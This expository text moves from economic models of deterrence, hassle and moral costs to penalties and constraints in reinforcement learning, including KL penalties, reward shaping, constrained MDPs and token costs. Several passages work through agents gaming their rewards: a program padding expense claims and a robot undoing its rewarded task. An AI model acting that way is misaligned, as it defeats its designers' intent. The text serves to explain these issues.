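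A higher chance of capture and a heavier punishment can deter an offender equally, but they cost the government different amounts. Catching more people takes more police, whereas a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. In Becker's model, the cheapest way to deter crime is therefore to combine heavy punishments with a low chance of capture, at least where offenders can pay. But if theft already carries the heaviest sentence, a thief faces no further punishment for killing a witness. The idea also fits the evidence poorly, since Chalfin and McCrary's 2017 review of deterrence research found more consistent evidence that extra police reduce crime than that longer sentences do.

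Delay may be part of the reason. Suppose the offender has a discount factor of 0.9 per month and would pay the fine of 500 a year after the offence. He then treats it like an immediate fine of about 141, so the expected fine falls from 50 to 14. Even with the better lock, he now expects a profit of 26 and offends. Impatience doesn't weaken the deterrent effect of effort, because effort is certain and comes before the gain.

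### Paying for effort

Employers have the opposite problem, since they want people to do more despite the cost. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) explains that much of microeconomics is about finding payment schemes that elicit enough effort, usually by offering people a share of the value they create.

Suppose each unit of effort e brings in $1 of revenue and the worker keeps a share s. Her effort costs her ce²/2, where c is larger for someone who finds the work harder. Her surplus is

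se − ce²/2.

One more unit of effort earns her s and costs her ce, so she stops when the two are equal, at e = s/c. With s at 0.5 and c at 0.01, she supplies 50 units of effort, earns $25 and has an effort cost of $12.50. Doubling c halves her effort. The same formula applies to dishonest work, so a salesman who lies to customers will put more effort into lying if his commission goes up.

In this model, a fixed cost can reduce effort to zero, but no finite value of c can, because the first bit of effort is almost no burden. When e = s/c, the worker's surplus is s²/(2c), which is $12.50 in the example. If she first has to complete a form that is as bad for her as losing $15, she makes no effort. If her share then rises to 0.6, her surplus before subtracting the burden of the form is $18, so her effort jumps from zero to 60 units.

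The model also implies that people on a fixed salary, for whom s is zero, make no effort. Many of them work hard, so something the formula leaves out must offset the cost, perhaps pride, a sense of duty or fear of dismissal.

### Small obstacles

In 1980, West Germany began to fine motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. Recorded motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 that year to about 54,000 in 1986 (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989). Many motorcycle thieves act on impulse and seldom have a helmet with them. Once the fines began, they had to plan ahead and carry one or risk a police stop. The fines made theft harder and riskier without giving anyone a new reason to think it was wrong.

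Most of the thieves do not seem to have switched to cars, since car thefts rose only from about 64,000 to 70,000. But thefts took six years to fall, and bicycle thefts were also lower at the end of the period than at the start, so helmets may not explain the whole decline.

Hassle also deters people from lawful acts. Staff at the US Social Security Administration's local offices help people apply for disability benefits, but other officials make the medical decisions. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. The effects lasted at least two years.

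The added burden seems small. The nearest open office was about ten minutes further away by car, the average wait at the counter rose by about five minutes, and applications took about three days longer to process. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to crowding at the remaining offices, 4% to the longer drive, and the rest to other burdens of changing offices. People on the verge of applying were apparently willing to give up $670 in expected benefits to avoid the crowding and $50 to avoid the drive.

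These figures imply that such people valued their time at $100 an hour, though the closures most affected people with low earnings. Either the hassle went well beyond the extra minutes, or people did not weigh it carefully against benefits that could last for years.

Reducing hassle can make people much more likely to act. Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012) had tax preparers offer to complete the American student-aid application for low- and moderate-income families, using the tax returns they had just prepared. Among families with a child finishing high school, the offer raised the share who applied for aid by about 16 percentage points and the share of children who went to college by about 8 points. Other families received an estimate of the aid they could get but no help with the form, and they did not apply significantly more often than families who received neither. This suggests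 that having to complete the form deterred families more than not knowing how much aid they could get.

Smaller conveniences often make less difference. Deshpande and Li cite studies in which opening more offices or allowing electronic filing had little or no effect on participation in a programme.

### Ordeals by design

Some economists have argued that governments should impose hassle on purpose. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) considered a government that wants to help poor people but can't easily tell who is poor. Suppose it offers $100 to anyone who queues for five hours. Someone who could earn $30 an hour would lose $150 by queuing, so he stays away. Someone who could earn $10 an hour would lose only $50, so she queues and ends up $50 better off. The queue wastes five hours of her time, but the government avoids paying people who don't need the money and can spend the savings on larger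 benefits for those who do.

The argument depends on the ordeal being less of a burden for the people the government wants to help. Suppose a complicated form replaces the queue and takes the better-paid man one hour and the worse-paid woman twelve. The form costs him $30 and her $120, so only he claims the $100. Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's model gives this result when the ordeal demands skill instead of time. Bertrand, Mullainathan and Shafir suggested in 2004 that hassle may also deter the neediest people for psychological reasons.

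The evidence is mixed. In Indonesia, Alatas and colleagues (2016) compared automatic enrolment in a welfare programme with a requirement to apply in person, and found that the requirement mostly kept out richer households. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) told elderly Americans that they probably qualified for food assistance, and offered some of them help applying. After nine months, 18% of those offered help had enrolled, compared with 11% of those given only the information and 6% of those given neither. But the people who enrolled because of the experiment were healthier and qualified for smaller benefits than the average recipient, so the hassle had been keeping out people with less need.

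The office closures had the opposite effect. Suppose 100 people applied before a closure and 50 of them qualified. If the number of applicants fell by 10% and the number who qualified fell by 16%, 90 applicants would remain, of whom 42 would qualify. Eight of the ten people who gave up would have received benefits, compared with half of all applicants. This assumes that the closure did not also weaken the applications of those who persisted. The closures discouraged people with little education the most. Deshpande and Li estimate that the social costs of the closures were 5.4 times the benefits, though the closures did more good than harm on the strictest view of who deserves support.

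A queue deters people who have more valuable uses for their time, and a form deters people who find forms difficult. Neither separates honest people from dishonest ones unless the two groups also differ in one of these ways. The two-hour expense form would protect the firm well only if employees who cheat were busier than honest employees or worse at paperwork.

### Hawks and Doves

In *King Solomon's Ring* (1949), the zoologist Konrad Lorenz described how a beaten wolf offers its neck to the winner, which growls and snaps but does not bite. By contrast, when he left two doves together in a cage, one pecked the other almost to death. Lorenz concluded that heavily armed animals have evolved inhibitions against killing their own kind, whereas doves, which can usually fly away from each other, have not. He later compared these inhibitions to morality, and thought they existed because they preserved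 the species.

The last claim has a serious weakness. If restraint helped the species but not the individual, a wolf born without the inhibition would win more fights and leave more cubs, and the inhibition would gradually die out.

Another explanation, from John Maynard Smith and George Price's "The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973), is that unrestrained fighting is dangerous for the animal that does it. Maynard Smith later put the idea into a simple game. Two animals compete for something worth V, such as a territory. A Hawk attacks and fights until it wins or is too badly injured to go on. An injury costs C. A Dove threatens but retreats if the other animal attacks.

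Let V be 20 and C be 50. Two Hawks each have an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 50, so each gets (20 − 50)/2 = −15 on average. Two Doves each win half the time without injury, so each gets 20/2 = 10 on average.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −15 | 20 |
| Dove | 0 | 10 |

In a population of Doves, a lone Hawk gets 20 from every contest while the others get 10, so Hawks leave more offspring and spread. In a population of Hawks, a lone Dove gets 0, which is better than −15, so Doves spread. If a proportion h of the population plays Hawk, the average payoffs are

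Hawk: −15h + 20(1 − h) = 20 − 35h

Dove: 0h + 10(1 − h) = 10 − 10h.

The payoffs to Hawk and Dove are equal when h, the proportion of Hawks, is 0.4, which is V/C. Hawks do better than Doves and increase when h is below this value, and they do worse and decline when it is above. The population therefore settles where 40% of animals are Hawks, or where each animal plays Hawk 40% of the time. If V were greater than C, every animal would play Hawk.

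The game also reproduces Lorenz's observation about well-armed animals. When C is 50, 16% of contests are between two Hawks, and each animal loses an average of 4 per contest to injury. If sharper teeth raise C to 100, only 20% of animals play Hawk, 4% of contests are between two Hawks, and the average loss falls to 2. More dangerous weapons thus lead to less damage, without any assumption that animals have an inhibition or act for the good of the species.

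Maynard Smith and Price explained why restraint would evolve, but not how it works in a living animal, which doesn't calculate V/C. Natural selection could have produced fear of injury, which would fade in an animal that was in no danger, or the fixed inhibition Lorenz described, which might persist even if the opponent had lost its teeth. Lorenz could therefore have been right about the mechanism but wrong about its origin. To tell the two mechanisms apart, an experimenter would have to change the danger to a particular animal and see whether it still holds back.

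The simple Hawk-Dove game doesn't explain why a winner spares a loser that has stopped fighting, because the contest ends as soon as one animal gives up. It also doesn't determine which of two animals plays Hawk. Later versions let the animals differ in strength, or let the owner of a territory fight while an intruder retreats.

Chimpanzees are more violent when attacking carries little risk. Wilson and colleagues (2014) collected 152 known or suspected killings by wild chimpanzees and found that the attackers typically outnumbered the victim by about eight to one, so each attacker was unlikely to be injured. This fits the idea that chimpanzees hold back when an attack could injure them. But about two-thirds of the killings were attacks on other communities, so chimpanzees might also have an inhibition that protects only members of their own group.

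### Putting a price on lying

People obey laws even when nobody could catch them. Becker's model explains this only if it includes costs other than effort and fines, so economists often extend it. *Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025) describes the usual approach as one in which people weigh the consequences of breaking a norm against other costs, some of which are not monetary.

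Levitt and List (2007) wrote utility as the sum of two parts:

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

In Levitt and List's model, W is the value of the wealth that an act a brings when the stakes are v. M is the act's moral cost or benefit, which depends on the stakes, the social norms n, and how closely other people are watching, s. Taking $60 from a friend's wallet might have a higher moral cost than claiming $60 from a large firm, and either might feel worse in front of a colleague. Levitt and List thought that wealth would usually matter more relative to morality as the stakes rose.

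A cost term may misdescribe a moral inhibition, but economists can at least try to measure it. They usually ask people to roll a die in private and report the result. If the die pays $1 per dot, honest reports will earn $3.50 on average, while people who care only about money will all report a six. Someone who rolls a one and reports it has given up $5, so whatever keeps her honest is worth at least that much to her.

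Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 experiments of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people took only about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. With the $1 die, the average report would be about $4.10.

A fixed moral cost doesn't fit the detailed results. If everyone had a moral cost of $3.50, people who rolled a one or a two would report a six and everyone else would tell the truth. Half of all reports would then be sixes, and none would be ones or twos. In Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), however, about 35% of participants reported the best result, 27% the second best, and 6% a result that paid nothing. Honest reporting would have produced about 17% of each. Some people must therefore have a much higher moral cost than others. The surplus of second-best reports also suggests that some participants lied without claiming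 the maximum. Someone whose moral cost is the same for every lie has no reason to do this unless she also wants to look honest.

If the moral cost of lying is equivalent to a fixed sum of money, raising the stakes should lead more people to lie. Abeler and colleagues found that it made little difference, even when people could gain as much as $50. Taken alone, this result suggests that people follow a rule against lying whatever the payoff, at least for the amounts a laboratory can offer. However, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) found that higher stakes did increase lying when nobody could expose the lie. In their experiment, people thought of a number, rolled a die, and then reported whether the two matched.

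Part of the measured moral cost is therefore probably a fear of being taken for a liar, which even someone who saw nothing wrong with lying could feel. Abeler and colleagues similarly concluded that people want both to be honest and to seem honest. Only the wish to be honest is a moral inhibition, but an estimate of M from a single experiment combines the two motives.

### Prices and sanctions

Becker's model treats a $50 fine for illegal parking the same as a $50 charge for legal parking. The legal scholar Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, argued that this misses the distinction between a price, which someone must pay to do something permitted, and a sanction, which is a burden the law places on someone for doing something forbidden.

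The two also affect behaviour differently. Suppose a factory saves 10x − x²/2 by dumping x tonnes of waste in a river. If it pays a price for each tonne, it dumps until the savings from one more tonne, 10 − x, equal the price. It dumps six tonnes at a price of 4 and five at a price of 5, so a small change in the price changes the amount dumped only slightly.

Now suppose the law permits five tonnes and imposes a sanction of 20 on anyone who dumps more. The factory saves 37.5 by staying at the limit. If it breaks the law, its best option is to dump ten tonnes, which saves 50, or 30 after the sanction. It therefore stays at the limit, and would still do so if the sanction fell to 15. If the sanction fell below 12.5, the factory would double its dumping. Changes in a sanction can therefore seem to have no effect on behaviour over a wide range, even though the factory is weighing the sanction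 against its savings throughout.

Cooter recommended prices where officials can measure the harm an act does, and sanctions where they know what behaviour they want but can't measure the harm. People may also infer from a sanction, but not from a price, that the act is wrong. If so, replacing one with the other could change their moral inhibitions as well as their costs.

### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence for this possibility comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late parents for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. The fine ended at the start of the seventeenth week. The average number of late arrivals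 per centre each week was as follows.

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. In the other centres, it didn't change significantly. The fine was small, about what a babysitter in Israel then earned in half an hour, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

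"A Fine Is a Price" offers two main explanations, one of which is that the fine for picking children up late removed a moral inhibition. Parents had regarded the teacher who waited as generous and felt they should not take advantage of her. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to pay it and be late as often as they wanted.

The other, non-moral explanation is that the fine changed what parents believed about the penalty for lateness. Their contract did not specify what would happen if they were late too often, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. They then inferred from the fine that the manager was lenient and that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect.

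A parent might value an extra half-hour at 30 shekels and feel no guilt about being late, but see a 2% chance of expulsion, which would be as bad as losing 2,000 shekels. Her expected penalty is 40 shekels, so she comes on time. When she learns that the only penalty is a fine of 10, she comes late and is 20 better off. Another parent, who values the half-hour equally, has never feared expulsion but comes on time because being late would cause her guilt as bad as losing 35 shekels. If the fine reduces her guilt to 5, she also comes late and is 15 better off. Cancelling the fine makes neither parent come on time again, provided that the first still thinks the manager is lenient and the second's guilt does not return.

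Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could not decide between the two explanations from their data. The moral explanation has more trouble with the last four weeks, when parents again paid nothing for being late and might have been expected to feel guilty again. To explain why they didn't, Gneezy and Rustichini added a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." To support the moral explanation, they cite another of their experiments, in which people promised a tiny payment for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people promised nothing. A payment can apparently change how people see a task, even when they learn nothing from it about possible punishments.

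A fine had the opposite effect in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. Deschamps and Pénin report that late pick-ups at the town's 32 leisure centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, after the town introduced a penalty. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained how lateness affected the staff. The penalty rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. Either explanation of the Haifa results is compatible with this, because the town had given parents moral reasons to be punctual and had also made clear that it could do worse than fine them. Lateness had been rarer to begin with, at about 0.6% of pick-ups, compared with nearly 5% in Haifa. Deschamps and Pénin also compared one year with the next, so something besides the fine may have changed.

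In survey experiments, people asked to imagine a fine like the one in Haifa have said they would be late less often, but their answers are only weak evidence of how they would respond to a real fine.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, separated the explanations more directly. They paid people in advance to do a task, and anyone who broke the agreement left extra work for a partner. Having to pay the partner for breaking the agreement, whether a low or a proportional amount, didn't change average performance, but it had opposite effects on two groups. People who had shown concern for others in a separate measure kept the agreement less often, while more selfish people kept it more often. When the payment went to the experimenter instead, people with concern for others became more likely to keep the agreement. This supports the moral explanation,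 because people can see a payment to the partner, but not to a third party, as compensation that makes the breach acceptable.

Whether a penalty is a fee or a fine affects behavior less predictably than Cooter's distinction might suggest. In *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024), participants could take money from another person and faced a fixed penalty if they did. Some paid it beforehand, as a fee, and others paid the same amount afterwards, as a fine. The fee reduced the total amount taken, while the fine had no significant overall effect. Both penalties stopped some people from taking anything and led others to take more.

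A penalty can lead someone to take more without weakening his moral motives. Teixeira gives the example of someone with 200 points who wants an equal split with a person who has 800. Without a penalty, he takes 300 and each ends up with 500. With a penalty of 100 points, he has to take 350 for each to end up with 450, so he looks greedier. Teixeira therefore compared choices in which the possible final amounts were the same with and without the penalty, and still found that participants who took money took more when there was a penalty.

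## Costs, penalties and constraints in reinforcement learning

The designer of a reinforcement-learning agent sets the agent's costs, whereas economists infer an agent's costs from its choices. A penalty is a number subtracted from the agent's reward when it performs a particular action.

### Steps, force and tokens

The simplest penalty is a fixed amount per step, like the one for the robot in the maze. Suppose another robot receives a reward of 20 for delivering a parcel across a garden and loses 1 for every step. The path takes 12 steps, for a total of 8. The direct route takes 5 steps, for a total of 15, so the robot learns to take it even though it tramples a flower bed. If the reward were only 4 and standing still had no penalty, the robot would learn to stay where it was.

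Robot designers often penalize force as well, to save energy and reduce wear, commonly by subtracting the square of the force from the reward at each moment. Suppose a robot can move a trolley by pushing with a force of 2 for four seconds or with a force of 4 for two seconds. The penalty is 4 × 2² = 16 for the gentle push and 2 × 4² = 32 for the hard push, so the robot pushes gently. The same parabolic cost fits people's choices about gripping a handle fairly well. If the designer also subtracts 10 per second, the total penalty is 56 for the gentle push and 52 for the hard one, so the robot pushes hard to finish sooner, much as the rat hurried when its time became more valuable.

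For a language model, the natural units to penalize are tokens (the words or fragments of words it produces) and tool calls, such as web searches. Both use computing time, which the company running the model pays for. Deducting reward for them during training passes part of that expense on to the model.

### Departures from a reference policy

A designer can also charge an agent for behaving differently from before. Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text, then train it further with rewards for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. To keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, they often subtract a charge for departing from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before this further training. The agent then maximises

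average reward − β × average of ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)),

where π(a) is the new probability of act a, and both averages are over the acts that the new policy chooses. The average logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Here β is the price of departing, so a high β keeps the agent close to its old behaviour. In the softmax rule, by contrast, β multiplied utility, and a high β made choices sharper.

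The best policy under this charge has an exact formula. Moving a little probability towards act a changes the objective at the rate r(a) − β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β, where r(a) is the reward for a. At the best policy this rate is the same for every act, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one act to another. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β),

where the symbol ∝ means that one must still divide by a constant to make the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives this formula and points out that it holds whether the reward comes from people's preferences or from a check of correctness.

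Suppose that before this training, an office program padded 1% of the expense claims it submitted, and that padding a claim now earns a reward 5 higher than submitting an honest one. The formula multiplies the original odds of padding, 1 to 99, by e^(5/β). If β is 1, that factor is about 148, so the odds become 148 to 99 and the program pads 60% of claims. If β is 2, the factor is about 12 and the program pads 11% of claims.

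| Price of departing (β) | Share of claims padded after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 2.7% |

With β at 1, always padding would earn a reward of 5 but incur a departure penalty of ln(100), or about 4.6, for a net reward of 0.4. Padding 60% of the time would earn 3 on average and incur a penalty of 2.1, for a net reward of 0.9.

The KL penalty deters rare acts less than their rarity might suggest. When the penalty's weight, β, is 1, an act with a probability of 1% under the reference policy needs a reward advantage of about 4.6 to reach 50%. An act with a probability of one in a million is 10,000 times rarer but needs an advantage of about 13.8, only three times as large. No reward can raise the probability of an act that starts at exactly zero, but language models give almost every sequence of words some small probability.

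The penalty for departing from the reference policy also applies whether the change is right or wrong. If the office program had padded 90% of claims before training, a shift to honest claims would incur the penalty. The penalty therefore protects good behaviour only when the reference policy already behaves well.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which researchers training language models largely rediscovered. If the reference policy gives every act the same probability, the formula reduces to the softmax rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as belief updating, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. On this reading, a reward advantage of 5 at β = 1 has the same effect as evidence that favours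 one hypothesis over another by 148 to 1.

When a task takes several steps, the agent also has to value a step by what may follow it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the rule, which replaces r(a) with

β × ln(average of exp(final reward/β)),

where the average is over the ways the reference policy might continue. Suppose that after a certain opening sentence, the reference policy would go on to earn 10 in one case out of ten and nothing otherwise. The ordinary average is 1. The rule gives about 1.6 with β at 10, but 7.7 with β at 1, because the agent can then cheaply steer towards the profitable continuation. A low price of departing therefore also encourages harmless first steps towards a profitable act.

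### Charges that cancel out

Some penalties don't change what an agent finally learns to do, but other changes to the reward can. When the main reward comes too rarely to learn from, designers often add small rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. These added rewards can teach the wrong behavior. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

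In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a designer tries to deter false claims in this way. She gives the page for entering a false claim a potential of −20 and every other state a potential of 0, with γ at 0.9. When the agent opens the page, it receives 0.9 × (−20) − 0 = −18. When it leaves the page one step later, it receives 0 − (−20) = 20, which is 18 when discounted back to the step when it opened the page. This reward exactly cancels the penalty whether the agent submits the false claim or closes the page, so a false claim that was worth filing before is still worth filing.

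The same cancellation happens on longer routes. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping changes the total reward for a path of T steps only by γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(first state). The agent's policy doesn't affect the first state, and the other term approaches zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) also shows that shaping lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking doesn't change.

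The original proof of this guarantee covers only tasks that go on forever or end in a state the agent can't leave, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that when a task stops after a fixed time, a difference in total reward can remain. For instance, if the working day ended while the false-claim page was still open, the penalty would count because the agent would never receive the reward that cancels it.

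A penalty deters an act only if it makes the act worse than its alternatives and the agent cannot recover the lost reward later. A plain penalty of 20 for submitting a false claim meets both conditions.

A penalty that cancels out can still deter an agent that has not finished learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with different estimates of how good its options are. An agent that starts with a low estimate for the false-claim page may avoid it for a long time. If it tries the page often enough, experience corrects the estimate, just as the child in the earlier example slowly loses his aversion to hitting once hitting has no bad results.

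### Penalties and constraints

A penalty of 10 stops an agent from taking an action that gains 5, but not one that gains 50. A designer who can't predict how large the gains will be may prefer a constraint, a limit on what the agent may do that is stated separately from its reward.

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the setting of states, actions and rewards described at the start, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a second signal, the cost, and a limit d. The agent has to find the policy π that

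maximises J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J is the expected total reward and J_C is the expected total cost.

Many algorithms solve this problem by turning the limit back into a penalty. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, they replace it with

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The agent adjusts π to increase this expression, while the algorithm adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't be negative, to decrease it. λ rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls, possibly to zero, when the agent stays well below it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) interprets λ as the "price" of violating the constraint.

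Suppose a program runs the factory that saves 10x − x²/2 by dumping x tonnes of waste, and its designer wants it to dump no more than five. A fixed penalty of 5 per tonne achieves this, just as a price of 5 did. If the designer instead sets a limit of five tonnes, the algorithm settles on a λ of 5 and the program dumps the same amount, so an observer could not tell from the dumping alone which method the designer had used.

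The two methods come apart when the savings change.

| Savings from dumping x tonnes | Dumping under a fixed penalty of 5 per tonne | Dumping under a limit of 5 tonnes | λ that enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Original | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Twice as large | 7.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ten times as large | 9.5 | 5 | 50 |

The limit is stricter than the penalty when dumping becomes more profitable, and more lenient when it becomes less profitable. A designer who knows how much harm each tonne does might therefore prefer the penalty, as Cooter argued about prices.

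The algorithm starts without the right λ and has to find it by trial and error. After each round, it adds a fraction of the excess cost to λ. Suppose the fraction is one half and the savings double when λ is 5. The program dumps 7.5 tonnes, 2.5 over the limit, so λ rises by 1.25 to 6.25. In the next round it dumps about 6.9 tonnes, and λ rises to about 7.2. Eventually λ approaches 10 and the dumping approaches five tonnes, but the program exceeds the limit in every round until then.

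*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) warns that the method often violates constraints during training, and so may not suit problems where safety matters then. λ can also overshoot, because it rises as long as the cost is above the limit and starts to fall only once the cost is below it, while the program may be slow to change its behaviour. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) shows that λ and the cost can swing back and forth as a result, and damps the swings by making λ also respond to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and how fast the cost is changing. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) recommends changing λ more slowly than the policy.

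A designer can also swap the roles of reward and cost. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), the constraint is a minimum level of success at the task, and the agent minimizes its costs while meeting it. This suits a robot that must open a door but should use no more force than it needs. An untrained agent can't meet the minimum, so λ, the weight on the constraint, grows at first and training concentrates on success.

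The protection lasts only while something keeps adjusting λ. If the designer fixes it at 5 and keeps training the program after the savings double, the program will learn to dump 7.5 tonnes, just as it would with a penalty alone.

An agent may satisfy the constraint and still do what the designer wanted to prevent, because the limit usually applies to an average. *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) defines this average as the expected total cost in one episode, or run of the task. A delivery robot limited to 0.01 collisions per delivery can collide, on average, once every 100 deliveries. If a bad collision counts as 10 ordinary ones, the robot may instead have a bad one every 1,000 deliveries.

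Setting the limit at zero rules out every policy with any chance of a collision. If even a parked robot might roll into someone, no policy satisfies the limit, which is the same problem that arose earlier with infinite moral costs. A constraint on an average is thus weaker than a moral side constraint, and an agent trained under such an average constraint need not represent anything as wrong.

### Pricing side effects

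The garden robot tramples flowers because nothing in its reward depends on them. A penalty of 10 for damaging the bed would fix this, since the direct route would then be worth 5 and the path 8. But the designer would also have to think of the garden hose, the neighbour's cat and everything else the robot could damage. An impact penalty is meant to discourage all such side effects at once by measuring how much the agent changes its surroundings and reducing its reward accordingly.

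The designer first has to decide what to compare those surroundings with. If the comparison is with the garden as the robot first found it, the robot loses reward when somebody else picks a flower, and may learn to stop them. If the comparison is with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, it may undo what it was rewarded for doing. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) gave the example of a robot that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The robot can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. They proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and penalizing the robot for situations that the action makes harder to reach.

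Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) charged for changes in what the agent could still achieve. In a simple version, the designer picks some additional goals, and the penalty is

w × average of |value of each goal after the act − its value after doing nothing|,

where w is a weight. Suppose the additional goals are reaching the gate and photographing the flowers, each worth 10. Trampling the bed leaves the first at 10 and reduces the second to 0, so the average change is 5. With w at 2 the penalty is 10, and the robot takes the path although nobody told it to protect flowers.

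The penalty is subtracted from the reward, so a larger gain still outweighs it. If an urgent parcel is worth 40 and each step subtracts 2, the path scores 16 and the route through the flower bed scores 20, so the robot tramples the flowers. Raising the penalty's weight, w, would prevent this, but a high enough w stops the robot from doing anything that changes its surroundings. An impact penalty also applies to good effects. It penalizes pulling a cat out of a pond as well as pushing it in, because both greatly change what is possible afterwards.

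### Charging language models for tokens and tool calls

Developers of language models now routinely charge for computation during training. The obvious method, which Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, take as their starting point, is to maximise the average of

R − λT,

where R is the reward for the task, T is the number of tokens and λ is now a fixed price per token. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each token costs 0.0001. An easy problem that takes 2,000 tokens is worth 0.8, but a hard one that takes 15,000 is worth −0.5, so the model does better to give up on it. A price low enough for hard problems would hardly discourage waste on easy ones.

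Kleinman and colleagues therefore replaced the length penalty with a limit that depends on the problem. The prompt specifies a percentage of effort. The model makes 16 attempts, and the researchers multiply the average length of the correct ones by 2.5. A correct answer is rewarded only if its length is below the requested percentage of that figure. If correct attempts average 4,000 tokens, the limit is 10,000 at 100% effort, 5,000 at 50% and 2,000 at 20%. The reward strongly favors staying under the limit but doesn't directly favor even shorter answers. At 40%, the limit equals the average length itself, so shorter answers lead to a tighter limit in later rounds.

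After this training, the models needed 1.9 to 3.7 times fewer tokens to reach their original accuracy on mathematics problems. On two tests of other subjects, GPQA Diamond and MMLU, they also used far fewer tokens but became less accurate. For comparison, Kleinman and colleagues tried ordinary penalties, varying the penalty per token with the effort requested. A small penalty shortened the answers but didn't teach the model to respond to the requested effort. A penalty ten times larger did teach it to respond, but also cut answers to fewer than 2,000 tokens and made them noticeably less accurate.

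Tool calls raise the same problem, since looking up one fact may take a single search while tracing a chain of facts may take ten. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, first examined 221 attempts at GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and running programs. They found that in 83% of the attempts the agent could have dropped at least one call or merged it with another.

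Their method gives each training task a reference budget before training starts. A language model reduces an earlier successful solution to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the budget. It also lists the evidence that the solution depends on. The cost of an attempt is then

u = (calls, counting repeated ones twice)/budget + share of the evidence not found,

and its reward is

value of the answer × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))].

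The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the bracket always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. γ controls how steeply the reward falls as u rises, and is not a discount factor here. A correct answer has a value of 1, and a wrong one earns partial credit of less than a third, in proportion to the evidence found. With γ at 1, some attempts score as follows.

| Attempt | Budget | u | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
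| Correct, 3 calls, all evidence found | 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 6 calls, all evidence found | 3 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Correct, 6 calls, all evidence found | 10 | 0.6 | 1.19 |
| Correct, no calls, no evidence found | 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, no calls, no evidence found | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Making six calls lowers the reward on an easy task and raises it on a hard one. A lucky guess made without any calls receives no more reward than a properly researched answer that uses the whole budget. Ye and colleagues also varied γ with a tag in the prompt, so that the penalty per call was about 2.25 times as large at low effort as at high effort.

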